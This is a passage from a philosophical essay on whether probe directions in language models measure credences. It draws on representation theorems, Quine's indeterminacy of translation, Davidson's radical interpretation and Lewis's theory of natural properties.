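Decision theorists face a similar freedom when they infer credences from choices. They rely on representation theorems, which show that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, with a single probability function and a utility function that measures how much the person values each outcome. These theorems alone don't establish that the probability function gives the person's credences because, as Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the expected utility rule.

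Suppose someone has credence 0.3 in rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has utility 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, while leaving it has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected utilities are 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6 for taking it and 0.7 × 10 = 7 for leaving it, so the person leaves it. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, illustrates Zynda's point by replacing each credence p with 9p + 1. Rain now gets 3.7 and dry weather 7.3. The decision rule also changes, so that each utility is multiplied by the new value and then subtracted once from the product.

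- Taking the umbrella: (3.7 × 8 − 8) + (7.3 × 6 − 6) = 59.4.
- Leaving it: (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63.

Both results are nine times the original expected utilities, so the person still leaves the umbrella. Under the ordinary rule, the new values would give 73.4 for taking it and 73 for leaving it, so the person would take it. The person's choices therefore constrain the degrees of belief and the decision rule only in combination.

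Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* offers a much stranger alternative, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8. It breaks every law of probability, but it ranks propositions in the same order as p, so it fits the same preferences about which proposition to stake a prize on. Other rivals are coherent. Elliott shows that very different probabilities can yield the same choices if utilities may depend on the state of the world. In the umbrella case, we can raise the credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.6, halve the utilities for rain and multiply those for dry weather by 1.75. The expected utilities are still 6.6 and 7, and additivity can't exclude this rival because 0.6 and 0.4 also sum to 1.

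Meacham and Weisberg report Zynda's conclusion that only what all order-preserving representations have in common is real. On this view, there is a fact about whether a person thinks A more likely than B, but not about whether they think it much more likely. If the same held for language models, a direction would be enough by itself, and the choice of slope or curve would only be a choice of notation. Meacham and Weisberg object that the missing magnitudes help explain behavior. Almost anyone would immediately choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A ranking alone doesn't explain this difference. It also gives no meaning to the claim that one person is more confident of A than another is, and researchers would presumably want to make such comparisons between models.

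Elliott takes a position between these two. We could write lengths on a scale where joining two rods means multiplying their numbers, if we also rewrote every law that mentions length. Similarly, scores of 0.2 for Ann, Ben and Cara can express credences of one third if we also change the rule for combining scores, so that we undo f, add the results, then apply f again. "Ann or Ben won" then gets f(2/3) = 0.8, and "Ann, Ben or Cara won" gets f(1) = 1. So three scores that add up to 0.6 don't prove that a model's beliefs are incoherent, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong curve.

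Additivity is thus partly a convention about how to write credences down. But whether any single curve makes a direction's scores additive is a factual question, which can sometimes be answered from the ranking alone. Meacham and Weisberg discuss de Finetti's condition that if A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C". Suppose a direction ranks "the train is late" above "the train is early", but "late or cancelled" below "early or cancelled". No increasing curve can make these scores additive, because every increasing curve preserves their order. Researchers could test a direction for such violations before choosing a slope or an offset, although passing the test would not guarantee that an additive scale exists.

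Rescaling can also describe a real psychological difference. Compare someone who has credence 0.7 and acts on it with someone who has credence 0.84 but is cautious about risk, and so gives it a weight of 0.7 when choosing. They make the same choices, but Elliott counts them as psychologically different because the second person's attitude to risk is a separate part of their mind. Similarly, a later layer of a network could flatten a steep signal before it affects the output. We could not then tell from the output alone whether the credence was 0.84 or 0.7.

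### Whether there is a credence to measure

All of this assumes that the model has credences. Meacham and Weisberg warn against inferring credences from a successful representation: a cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank teller, but it isn't one. Keeling and Street similarly take a credence in a language model to be a real state that helps to explain behaviour, as it does in people, and they don't think successful probes show that a model has one. A probe could predict truth better than chance if the model had desires whose strength was correlated with truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, since a model that only sorted statements into true and false, with some noise, would also produce intermediate scores.

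Scores that were additive over many unrelated statements would count against both alternatives, whereas high accuracy fits both well. Strengths of desire have no evident reason to add up. Someone who wants tea to degree 0.6 and coffee to degree 0.6 needn't want "tea or coffee" to degree 1.2. There is also no reason to expect a noisy sorter to give each of ten lottery tickets a score of 0.1.

Credences read from output probabilities must pass the same test. Hofweber and colleagues defend the ratio of assent to assent plus dissent. This ratio satisfies the negation law if we read dissent from a statement as assent to its negation, but it doesn't guarantee additivity. "Did Ann win?", "Did Ben win?" and "Did Cara win?" are separate prompts, and nothing in the definition makes their three ratios sum to one, even if exactly one of the candidates won.

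The ratio also has a free slope, because a language model divides its logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and the user can change that number. Keeling and Street point out that the model's answers therefore depend partly on a setting unrelated to its beliefs. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has exactly the same effect as f, so 0.7 becomes 0.84. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is a principled choice. That seems reasonable for output probabilities, but it doesn't help with a probe, which played no part in the model's training.

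Calibrating the probe against labelled statements would hide any overconfidence in the model, so it doesn't supply the missing standard. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are true. Researchers could achieve this by grouping labelled statements by position along the direction and giving each group a score equal to the proportion that are true. But if the model has credence 0.84 in statements of which only 70% are true, the calibrated probe will score them 0.7, and the model will look well calibrated when it isn't.

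A better way to fix the curve would be to use cases where we know what the credence ought to be, such as lotteries and evidence of known strength. For example, we could tell the model that someone tossed a fair coin to choose between two urns, one with seven red balls out of ten and the other with three, and then drew a red ball. The credence that it came from the first urn should be 0.7. If the ball is put back and a second draw from the same urn is also red, the credence should rise to 0.84. A probe with twice the right slope would give 0.84 and then 0.97. We could then keep the curve that fits these cases and check whether it also makes scores additive on unrelated subjects, such as geography or medicine.

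Finding a curve that makes the scores additive would support the credence interpretation in a way that negation consistency cannot. If no curve could make them additive, the result would be harder to interpret, because the scores might come from a model with incoherent credences or from a direction that doesn't carry credences at all. Hofweber and colleagues draw a related distinction between a person with contradictory beliefs, who violates the norms of rationality, and a toaster, to which those norms don't apply.

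## Quine and Davidson on rival interpretations that fit all the evidence

W. V. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a stranger's language could all fit everything the stranger might ever say or do, and that no fact would then make one of them the correct translation. If his argument also applies to probe directions, there may be no right answer about which direction is the model's credence. Whether the argument applies depends on what the rival directions disagree about and which facts may count as evidence.

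### Translating "gavagai"

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist translating a language that no outsider has learned, without an interpreter. The linguist can observe only what strikes the speakers' senses and how they respond. Quine calls this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" with and without rabbits present and notes whether the speaker agrees.

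The linguist needs to know which response means "yes". Suppose the speaker always answers either "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist then has the same problem as someone with a CCS probe who doesn't know which end of the direction means "true". Quine suggests repeating the speaker's own remarks back to them. If they usually reply "Evet", it probably means "yes".

The linguist can now find out which stimulations would prompt the speaker to agree with "Gavagai" and which to disagree. Quine calls this pair of classes the sentence's stimulus meaning. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, they match as whole sentences, but the word "gavagai" may still not apply to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on its rabbit, and rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. A speaker whose word applied to parts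 or stages would agree on exactly the same occasions as one whose word applied to rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Since the ear and the foot are different parts, a "yes" seems to show that "gavagai" means the whole animal. But if the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" actually means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who talks about parts should also say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a long dispute over whether such questions can rule out a rival translation. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor argued in different ways that they can. Christopher Hookway replied that further changes elsewhere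 in the translation could always make the rivals fit the evidence equally well again, though the results might look very odd.

In practice, any linguist would choose "rabbit". Quine notes that linguists prefer to interpret short words as referring to conspicuous whole things. He doesn't object to this preference, as long as nobody mistakes it for a law about how the speakers use their language. Researchers who prefer simple directions in a network might likewise need to avoid mistaking their preference for a law about how the network works.

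### Reference and whole sentences

Quine later complained that readers had made too much of the rabbit example. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (Raatikainen, 2005) quotes his 1990 remark that "Gavagai", as a sentence, has the firm translation "Lo, a rabbit". He meant the example to show that translating the sentence doesn't settle what the word refers to, which he came to call the inscrutability of reference. His stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is about whole sentences. According to it, two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still translate one of their sentences into English sentences that aren't even roughly equivalent and might differ in truth value.

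Quine's main argument for the inscrutability of reference uses proxy functions, which replace each object with another. A language with three names and two predicates is enough to see how they work. Let the image of Paris be Lyon, the image of Lyon be Berlin, and the image of Berlin be Paris. On the rival interpretation, each name refers to the image of its usual referent, and each predicate applies to the images of the things it usually applies to:

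| Expression | Usual interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Lyon |
| "Lyon" | Lyon | Berlin |
| "Berlin" | Berlin | Paris |
| "is a capital" | Paris, Berlin | Lyon, Paris |
| "is in France" | Paris, Lyon | Lyon, Berlin |

"Paris is a capital" is still true, because "Paris" now refers to Lyon, and "is a capital" now applies to Lyon. "Berlin is in France" is still false, because "Berlin" now refers to Paris, and "is in France" no longer applies to Paris. The other four simple sentences also keep their truth values, since the rival predicate applies to an object's image exactly when the usual predicate applies to the object. So do sentences with "not", "and", "some" or "every". "Exactly one capital is in France" is true on both interpretations, because of Paris on the usual one and Lyon on the rival. Three objects can be rearranged in 3! = 6 ways, including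 the one that moves nothing, so even this tiny language has five rivals to the usual interpretation.

Hilary Putnam made the construction famous by using it against the realist view that our words have fixed links to objects that exist independently of our minds. He argued that even the truth values of all our sentences would not determine what any word refers to. Williams (2005) points out in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* that this argument assumes an interpretation is correct if it gives our sentences the right truth values. Someone who thinks that "Paris" refers to Paris because the city is causally connected to uses of the name can reject the rival interpretations.

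### Solving for belief and meaning together

Donald Davidson replaced Quine's radical translation with what he called radical interpretation. In a 1973 paper, he asked how an interpreter could construct a theory that gives the conditions under which each of a stranger's sentences is true. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the stranger holds true, and when. For example, the stranger may hold "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby.

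Whether people hold a sentence true depends on what it means and what they believe. The interpreter knows neither, so a theory of interpretation has to supply both at once, as Davidson put it in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may use "blue" to mean green and be right about emeralds, or she may mean blue and be wrong about them. Her remarks about emeralds fit both accounts.

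Davidson's solution is charity, the assumption that the speaker is reasonable and largely right about the world. This lets the interpreter hold her beliefs fixed while working out what her sentences mean. If she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining, the interpreter supposes that she believes it is raining, and so guesses that the sentence means that it is raining. The interpreter can correct this guess after further observation. Charity may also require attributing a false belief to her, if that makes better sense of her behaviour as a whole.

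The interpreter still has some freedom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that an interpreter could choose either account of the emeralds and keep to it. He also accepted that "Rome" could refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, if "is a city in Italy" applied to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. This did not worry him, because he thought the rival interpretations were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Unlike Quine, he did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

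The same kind of trade-off can make a seemingly incoherent probe coherent. Swapping true and false turned credences of 0.9 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.7 in "A and B" into an incoherent 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. But suppose that A means what we would express by "not A", B means "not B", and "and" means "or". The third sentence then means "not A or not B", and 0.3 is a coherent credence for it, the same one the original probe gives to that proposition. Under this interpretation, the two probes describe the same credences, as two temperature scales describe the same temperatures.

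Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that a model's sentences mean what they mean in English. The assumption is reasonable for a model that learned from English text, but it also rules out the changes in meaning that made Davidson's rival interpretations harmless. If the meaning of "Cats are mammals" stays fixed, a direction that scores it 0.9 and another that scores it 0.1 can't both be right about the model's credence.

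### The thesis that probes resemble

Permuting the objects that words refer to preserves the truth values of whole sentences. On the rival interpretation, "Paris is a capital" is true if the image of Paris under the permutation is the image of a capital, which holds exactly when Paris is a capital. So a credence of 0.9 in the sentence can stay at 0.9, and the inscrutability of reference makes no difference to a probe that scores whole statements. Conflicting directions are nearer to Quine's stronger thesis, because they yield different credences for the same statements.

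We can produce this kind of disagreement by permuting possible situations instead of objects. Take the earlier example of A ("cats are mammals") and B ("Paris is in Spain"), with a weight of 0.4 on both being true, 0.3 on only A, 0.2 on only B and 0.1 on neither. If we exchange the first weight and the last, the credences change as follows:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
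| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A or B | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The new credences are coherent, since the weights are the same four numbers and still sum to one. But the answers to both A and B have changed from yes to no. The laws of probability don't determine which case gets which weight, just as the truth values of sentences didn't determine which name referred to which object.

The resemblance to Quine's thesis is still incomplete, because his rival manuals fit everything speakers are disposed to say, whereas a direction that passes a coherence test may not fit the model's behaviour at all. Quine's linguist could never translate "Gavagai" as "There is no rabbit here", since speakers agree with it when they see rabbits. Statements that the prompt settles could provide a similar test for language models. If a prompt says that the ball is in the box, and the model then answers questions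 about the ball correctly, a direction that scores "The ball is in the box" at 0.1 is a poor candidate. Such checks would remove many of the shuffled credences, but they would help less with statements that are far from anything in the prompt. Quine expected the same pattern in translation, where sentences about visible rabbits cause little trouble and sentences like "Neutrinos lack mass" cause a great deal.

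Quine also had no worked example of two complete manuals that fit all the evidence. He said that producing one would mean doing the whole work of translation twice. For probes, the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues supply any number of rivals, but only against the much weaker evidence of the CCS loss, so they don't provide an actual pair of conflicting interpretations that fit all the evidence either.

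### A test for whether there is a fact

Even if two incompatible accounts fit all possible evidence, a fact may still make one of them true. A. W. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, calls the choice between them merely underdetermined if there is such a fact and indeterminate if there is not. For Quine, the relevant facts are physical. Two theories of the universe might fit the same observations but require different arrangements of physical states, in which case only one matches the actual arrangement. He thought that two incompatible translation manuals could fit exactly the same physical arrangements, so that no fact would make one of them correct and the other wrong.

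Noam Chomsky objected that all scientific theories go beyond the evidence, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees or tables. He saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed how translation differs. Accepting a theory of nature settles the facts about trees, but two translators who accept the same theory could still translate a foreign physicist differently. One might credit the physicist with our own physics, and the other with a rival theory that makes the same predictions about everything observable. According to Quine, nothing in the theory of nature they share determines which translator is right.

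This explains how indeterminacy would differ from ordinary scientific uncertainty, but it doesn't show that translation is indeterminate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk objects that the argument works only if there are no facts about translation beyond how the observation sentences match up, which is close to what Quine had to prove. Quine himself stopped favouring the argument for cases where one of the two theories is our own. In a comment that Raatikainen quotes, he says that a translator would favour agreement and interpret the foreigners as holding our physics.

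For a probe, the test is whether the rival directions would remain if we knew every weight, every activation and the result of every intervention (changing an activation and then letting the network run on). The answer depends on whether the directions are functionally equivalent, divergent or conflicting.

Functionally equivalent directions agree about every statement of interest, so they aren't rival accounts of which statements the model believes. We might still ask which vector is the credence. If the network used only one of them, that would be a fact in its favour. If it used both in the same way, or neither, the question might have no answer even with complete knowledge, but this would matter no more than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. (If the two directions differed in confidence, the scale would be in dispute, as it was for slopes and curves.)

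Divergent directions are a case of underdetermination. They agree on the statements tested so far but differ on others, and we can record the model's activations on those others. Jayabahu's two probes, for example, seemed interchangeable until the model had to answer a rival instead of an ally. With complete knowledge, no divergent directions would remain, because any two directions would either agree on every statement or conflict on at least one.

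A choice between conflicting directions could be either underdetermined or indeterminate. A complete record of activations wouldn't be enough to settle it, but interventions might be. Schouten and Bloem, for example, found two directions on COPA, one for pleasantness and one probably for truth. If moving activations along the truth direction changed the model's answers and moving them along the pleasantness direction did not, that difference would distinguish the two, and the choice would have been merely underdetermined. It would be indeterminate if two conflicting directions were alike in everything that could make a direction a credence, including all their effects on the network. None of the CCS experiments described so far has produced such a pair.

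### How much internal access can settle

The test allows much more evidence than Quine did. His linguist has the speakers' behaviour and their dispositions to behave, and he insisted that behaviour includes blushing, stammering and running away as well as agreeing and disagreeing. Davidson's interpreter also works from observed behaviour, but may describe it as holding sentences true. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that even this evidence is not enough for the interpreter to reach Davidson's goal.

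In his 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how we could get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis called this formulation unduly individualistic because it considered Karl apart from others of his kind. Chalmers proposes a version for computers, which he calls computational interpretation. For a neural network, the interpreter would know the structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about the environment. Nobody could collect such facts about Karl, but Chalmers thinks we can come close to having them for an AI system.

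This extra knowledge should exclude many interpretations that behaviour alone allows, because two systems can behave alike and work differently inside. Moore mentions facts about the nervous system, and about causal relations between words and things, as candidates for settling what words refer to. Quine set aside each person's "idiosyncratic neural routings" because he wanted to describe the usage that a community teaches its members. That reason doesn't apply to probes, because someone who asks what a particular network believes is interested in its individual routings.

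Many critics have considered Quine's behaviourism a sufficient reason to reject his indeterminacy thesis. Raatikainen argues that Quine relied on a modest version, on which we learn language by observing what other people say and do, so the meanings we learn can't go beyond what such observation could teach. This seems hard to deny, but Raatikainen notes that it doesn't assume behaviourism about beliefs or desires. A community doesn't teach credences through shared use, so Quine's strongest reason for restricting the evidence about meaning gives us no reason to restrict the evidence about credence.

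Quine considered whether the nervous system could settle a translation. He was willing to grant that a bilingual's brain is in the same state for a sentence and its correct translation. The bilingual would then have a private translation manual "in his nerves", but another bilingual could have an incompatible one and still use each language in the same way, except when translating between them. Neither brain would show that its manual was the correct one for everybody. This is a good reply about the meanings of public words, but it has less force for credences, since two networks with the same outputs and different internal states might have different credences.

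But Quine's view is harder to answer when stated more generally. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes him as saying that questions about sameness of meaning have no determinate answer except insofar as speech dispositions, "known or unknown", settle them. The indeterminacy would therefore remain even if the linguist knew every disposition. Similarly, a complete list of a model's weights and activations doesn't specify which of them are beliefs, so we need a rule for identifying beliefs from those numbers. One rule might be that a model's credence is whatever its later layers use to decide what to assert, and another that it is whatever varies most reliably with the truth. If these rules select different directions, we can't determine which rule is correct by learning more about the network. Chalmers says that nobody has a complete theory of this kind, and that theories based on use often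 leave many indeterminacies. He reports that philosophers increasingly combine use with information, meaning what a state correlates with.

Lewis was less willing than Quine to conclude that there is no fact about which interpretation is right. He accepted that there might be no fact about whether a word refers to rabbits or to their time-slices, because a language could have a good grammar of either kind. But he did not expect two interpretations to satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still give Karl radically different beliefs. If that did happen, he would infer that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

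A researcher with two conflicting directions could adopt the same attitude and keep looking for constraints. But the researcher can always add a constraint that favours the direction they like, and Quine would regard it as another rule of thumb, like the preference for short words. Lewis therefore needed constraints that describe something real about the subject or the world. He later proposed that some contents are more eligible than others, whatever the interpreter prefers.

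## Lewis's proposal that some contents are more eligible than others

David Lewis thought that the world can help determine which interpretation of a subject is correct, because some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities among things, while others are arbitrary groupings. He developed this idea in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). On his proposal, the correct interpretation fits the evidence and also assigns fairly natural contents, so an interpretation can be incorrect even if the correct one fits the evidence no better. Quine, by contrast, held that if two interpretations fit everything a subject is disposed to do, nothing makes one of them correct.

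### Why fit is not enough

Putnam argued that an ideal theory of the world, one that passes every test we could devise, cannot be false. His argument assumes that our words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, a view that Lewis calls global descriptivism. For example, suppose a theory has only two sentences, "Some things are dogs" and "Some things are not dogs". In a world that contains two stars and nothing else, we can let "dog" apply to one star and not to the other, which makes both sentences true. We can find such an interpretation for any consistent theory, provided that the world contains enough things.

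Lewis found Putnam's conclusion incredible and inferred that something else must constrain reference. Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he looked for the constraint in the things we refer to. Most classes are gerrymandered. Only a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences, and these are eligible to be what a word stands for. If "dog" can apply only to an eligible class, a world of stars may contain no suitable class, so the theory about dogs can be false.

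Putnam replied to all such proposals that stating a constraint just adds a sentence to the total theory, which we can reinterpret along with the others. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, and that making the sentence describing it come out true is not enough. Similarly, if building regulations require a bridge to carry ten tonnes, a builder can't comply by reinterpreting the word "carry".

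Lewis's proposal also bears on Quine's suspicion that every extra constraint is the interpreter's rule of thumb. Lewis holds that being natural is part of what makes something a content, just as he holds that belonging to a simple and informative system is part of what makes something a law of nature. He therefore denies that the preference for natural contents is only a habit of interpreters or a discovery that people happen to think about natural properties, either of which would make it a rule of thumb.

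### Measuring naturalness by definition

Lewis uses "property" so broadly that every class of things, however mixed, has a corresponding property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his remark that almost all properties in this sense are causally irrelevant. A small minority are perfectly natural, and Lewis expected physics to discover them. His examples are mass, charge, and the colour and flavour of quarks.

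Few of our words stand for perfectly natural properties, so naturalness has to come in degrees. Lewis suggests that "chains of definability" connect less natural properties to the perfectly natural ones. The chains are long for cats, pencils and puddles, and far longer for utterly miscellaneous classes. Lewis would accept Dorr and Hawthorne's example, in *Naturalness*, that negative charge is far more natural than the property of either having negative charge or belonging to a spoon.

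*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) turns this into a toy measure that counts the connectives, such as "and" and "or", in a property's shortest definition. Lower scores are better. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are perfectly natural, the property of having both scores 1. An interpretation's score is the sum of the scores of the properties it assigns, so if three predicates get properties that score 3, 5 and 4, the total is 12. An interpretation that permutes the objects, which adds one connective to each definition, has a worse score of 15.

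The best-known example is Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so a speaker's past use of "green" fits either meaning. On Lewis's view, "green" means green because green is the more natural property. But the word "grue" refers to grue, since Goodman's explicit definition outweighs the property's low eligibility. Lewis therefore looks for the best balance of eligibility and fit. He admits that their relative weight is vague and that some indeterminacy will remain. In a footnote he says that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, so reference in Quine's own example may remain indeterminate.

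Eligibility acts as a default. Saul Kripke's "quaddition" gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever either number exceeds some bound. A pupil who has only added small numbers has done nothing that rules out an intention to quadd. Lewis replies that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so the pupil counts as intending to add unless something positive points towards quadding. A similar rival to truth is the property a sentence has if it is true and has fewer than fifty words, or is false and has fifty or more. If we knew only how a network treats short sentences, the default would favour truth over this rival, but we can usually test the network on long sentences too.

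### Beliefs and desires that compensate for each other

Lewis prefers to explain thought first and language afterwards. He asks what a person believes and wants, given the causal roles of their internal states. An interpretation must assign contents to those states so that sensory evidence produces suitable beliefs, and beliefs and desires together produce suitable behaviour. Lewis argues that absurd interpretations can still meet these requirements, because a mistake about beliefs can cancel a mistake about desires.

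In his simplified model, an interpretation consists of a probability C and a value V for each possible world. Two worlds are equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Suppose Karl can eat an apple or leave it, and that everything he hasn't observed is either ordinary or horrendous:

| Karl's action | Unobserved things | C and V, sensible | C and V, perverse |
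|---|---|---|---|
| Eats | Ordinary | 0.45 and 10 | 0.05 and −10 |
| Eats | Horrendous | 0.05 and −10 | 0.45 and 10 |
| Leaves it | Ordinary | 0.45 and 6 | 0.05 and −14 |
| Leaves it | Horrendous | 0.05 and −14 | 0.45 and 6 |

On the sensible interpretation, the expected value of eating is (0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.5 = 8, and that of leaving the apple is (0.45 × 6 − 0.05 × 14) / 0.5 = 4, so Karl eats it. The perverse interpretation exchanges the numbers of equivalent worlds. It gives the same expected values, 8 and 4, and so the same behaviour. But it raises Karl's credence that unobserved things are horrendous from 0.1 to 0.9, and makes him want them to be. (This calculation uses expected value conditional on each action. In a note to *Against Magnetism* (2013), Wolfgang Schwarz points out that choices are known to leave beliefs and desires open in that version of decision theory, whereas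 in Leonard Savage's they do not.)

To exclude such interpretations, Lewis adds a principle of charity, which requires that a subject's attitudes be reasonable for someone who has lived that subject's life. He holds that charity favours natural contents. An interpreter should therefore credit people with beliefs about green things rather than grue things, and with wanting a long life rather than wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

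Naturalness doesn't always rule out the perverse interpretation, however. Suppose a language model answers "France" when asked where Paris is. We could say that it has credence 0.9 that Paris is in France and tends to assert what it believes, or that it has credence 0.1 and tends to assert what it disbelieves. The first interpretation corresponds to a probe, and the second to the same probe with true and false swapped. Both concern the proposition that Paris is in France, so neither has the more natural content. One reason to doubt the second is a different principle of charity, the presumption that a subject doesn't aim to assert falsehoods. That presumption is less secure for a system that developers might have trained to deceive.

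### Eligibility as simplicity, and where it goes wrong

It may look as if Lewis added eligibility only to escape Putnam's argument. Williams defends him by deriving it from three claims that Lewis accepted for other reasons:

- The correct theory of what words mean is the best theory of the evidence about how people use sentences.
- Simplicity is one of the things that make a theory better.
- To compare theories for simplicity, we must first write them in perfectly natural terms.

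The third claim comes from Lewis's account of laws. Without it, anyone could make a theory of physics maximally simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where the theory holds, and stating the single axiom "Everything is F". When we write a theory of meaning in perfectly natural terms, the clause for "atom" has to spell out what an atom is. The length of that clause is the property's definition length, so the most eligible theory is also the simplest. The derivation makes eligibility part of a general standard for theories, which is a better reason to accept it than avoiding a paradox.

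The same derivation exposes a weakness. Williams considers a community whose obvious truths are consistent with there being only finitely many things. A theorem of logic guarantees an interpretation on which all those truths are about numbers. Its clauses can list the numbers that each predicate applies to, so its length is finite whatever the physical world is made of. The intended interpretation has to define people and tables in terms of the most basic particles, so its length depends on the world's physical makeup.

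Suppose the list has length 1,000 and the intended interpretation has length 600. In some worlds that look exactly like ours, quarks consist of smaller particles, those consist of smaller ones again, and so on, and each layer adds 100 to the length of the intended interpretation. With five extra layers, its length is 1,100, so the list is more eligible. The inhabitants behave as we do, but their word "table" refers to numbers. Worse, we don't know how long the real definitions are, so we can't rule out that our own world is like this.

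Williams later examined three ways to repair the theory. One is to allow perfectly natural properties in biology, geology and other sciences of large things, which would shorten the definitions. But people also talk about shoes and string, which no science defines. And if biology has perfectly natural properties, it is hard to say why psychology shouldn't have them too. Belief might then be a basic property, even though the theory was supposed to explain it.

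Another repair treats "more natural than" as basic and gives up definition length. We then need a way to get from a ranking of properties to a ranking of whole interpretations. Suppose interpretations A, B and C assign properties to "rock", "tree" and "human", and naturalness ranks them as follows:

| Word | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A | B | C |
| "tree" | B | C | A |
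| "human" | C | A | B |

Interpretation A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no interpretation beats both of the others. Adding up scores would avoid such cycles, but a ranking alone doesn't provide scores to add.

The remaining repair measures definitions in the interpreter's own language, such as English. Williams calls this parochial eligibility. Its great advantage is that we could actually write the definitions. But suppose French speakers apply "vert" to a range of shades slightly bluer than what English speakers call "green". Because English has a short word for green and none for the bluer range, the parochial measure wrongly favours interpreting "vert" as green. Probing has the same risk. A network might track a property that is close to truth but that we have no word for, and a measure based on our vocabulary would favour calling it truth.

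### Is naturalness a separate constraint?

Williams directs his objection at global descriptivism, and says he hasn't shown that it applies to Lewis's own theory of language, which explains meaning by conventions. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that the objection doesn't apply to that theory. On his reading, naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, reasonableness affects which beliefs charity assigns, and those beliefs fix what sentences mean. "Use plus naturalness" is then only a useful approximation, which works when we already know which objects speakers apply a predicate to and fails in extreme cases like the one with numbers.

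In his example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels then walks to the fridge. The walk makes sense if the sentence meant that beer is in the fridge, but we would have no good explanation of it if the sentence stated a fact about numbers. This reply seems convincing, but it uses much richer evidence than Williams allowed. It relies on what hearers do after they come to believe a sentence, whereas Williams's argument used only which sentences people accept.

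Weatherson also distinguishes two kinds of naturalness that Lewis ran together. Metaphysically natural properties make for real similarity and appear in laws. Epistemically natural properties are ones we may generalise about without first having evidence that it is safe to do so. Colours are epistemically natural but not particularly metaphysically natural. Being in a world where all emeralds are green is no better a mark of similarity than being in a world where all emeralds are grue, since everything in such a world has the property. Yet seeing green emeralds gives us good reason to believe that we are in the first world rather than the second. Weatherson concludes that epistemic naturalness is the kind that matters for content.

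Schwarz would give naturalness an even smaller role. He uses "magnetism" for the view that a word's meaning depends partly on use and partly on how natural the candidate meanings are, and argues that there is no evidence Lewis ever held it. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) lists several problems with combining magnetism and global descriptivism. The combined view ignores conventions, speakers' beliefs and causal connections. It also gives absurd results for simple languages. Suppose a community has only three sentences, for "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining", and uses them successfully to report the weather. Their total theory on a given day might be the single sentence "it's snowing", which many natural interpretations would make true.

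Schwarz accepts that naturalness constrains the contents of thought in Lewis's theory, but doubts that it is needed even there. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. She might want a soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, or she might want a saucer of mud and think that ordering soup is how to get one. Mud is hardly less natural than soup, so naturalness can't exclude the second desire. We exclude it because people don't generally want mud, and we can exclude the first for the same kind of reason. This argument is fairly strong for people, because we know a great deal about what they want. We know much less about what language models want or expect, so without naturalness we would have fewer grounds for excluding strange interpretations of them.

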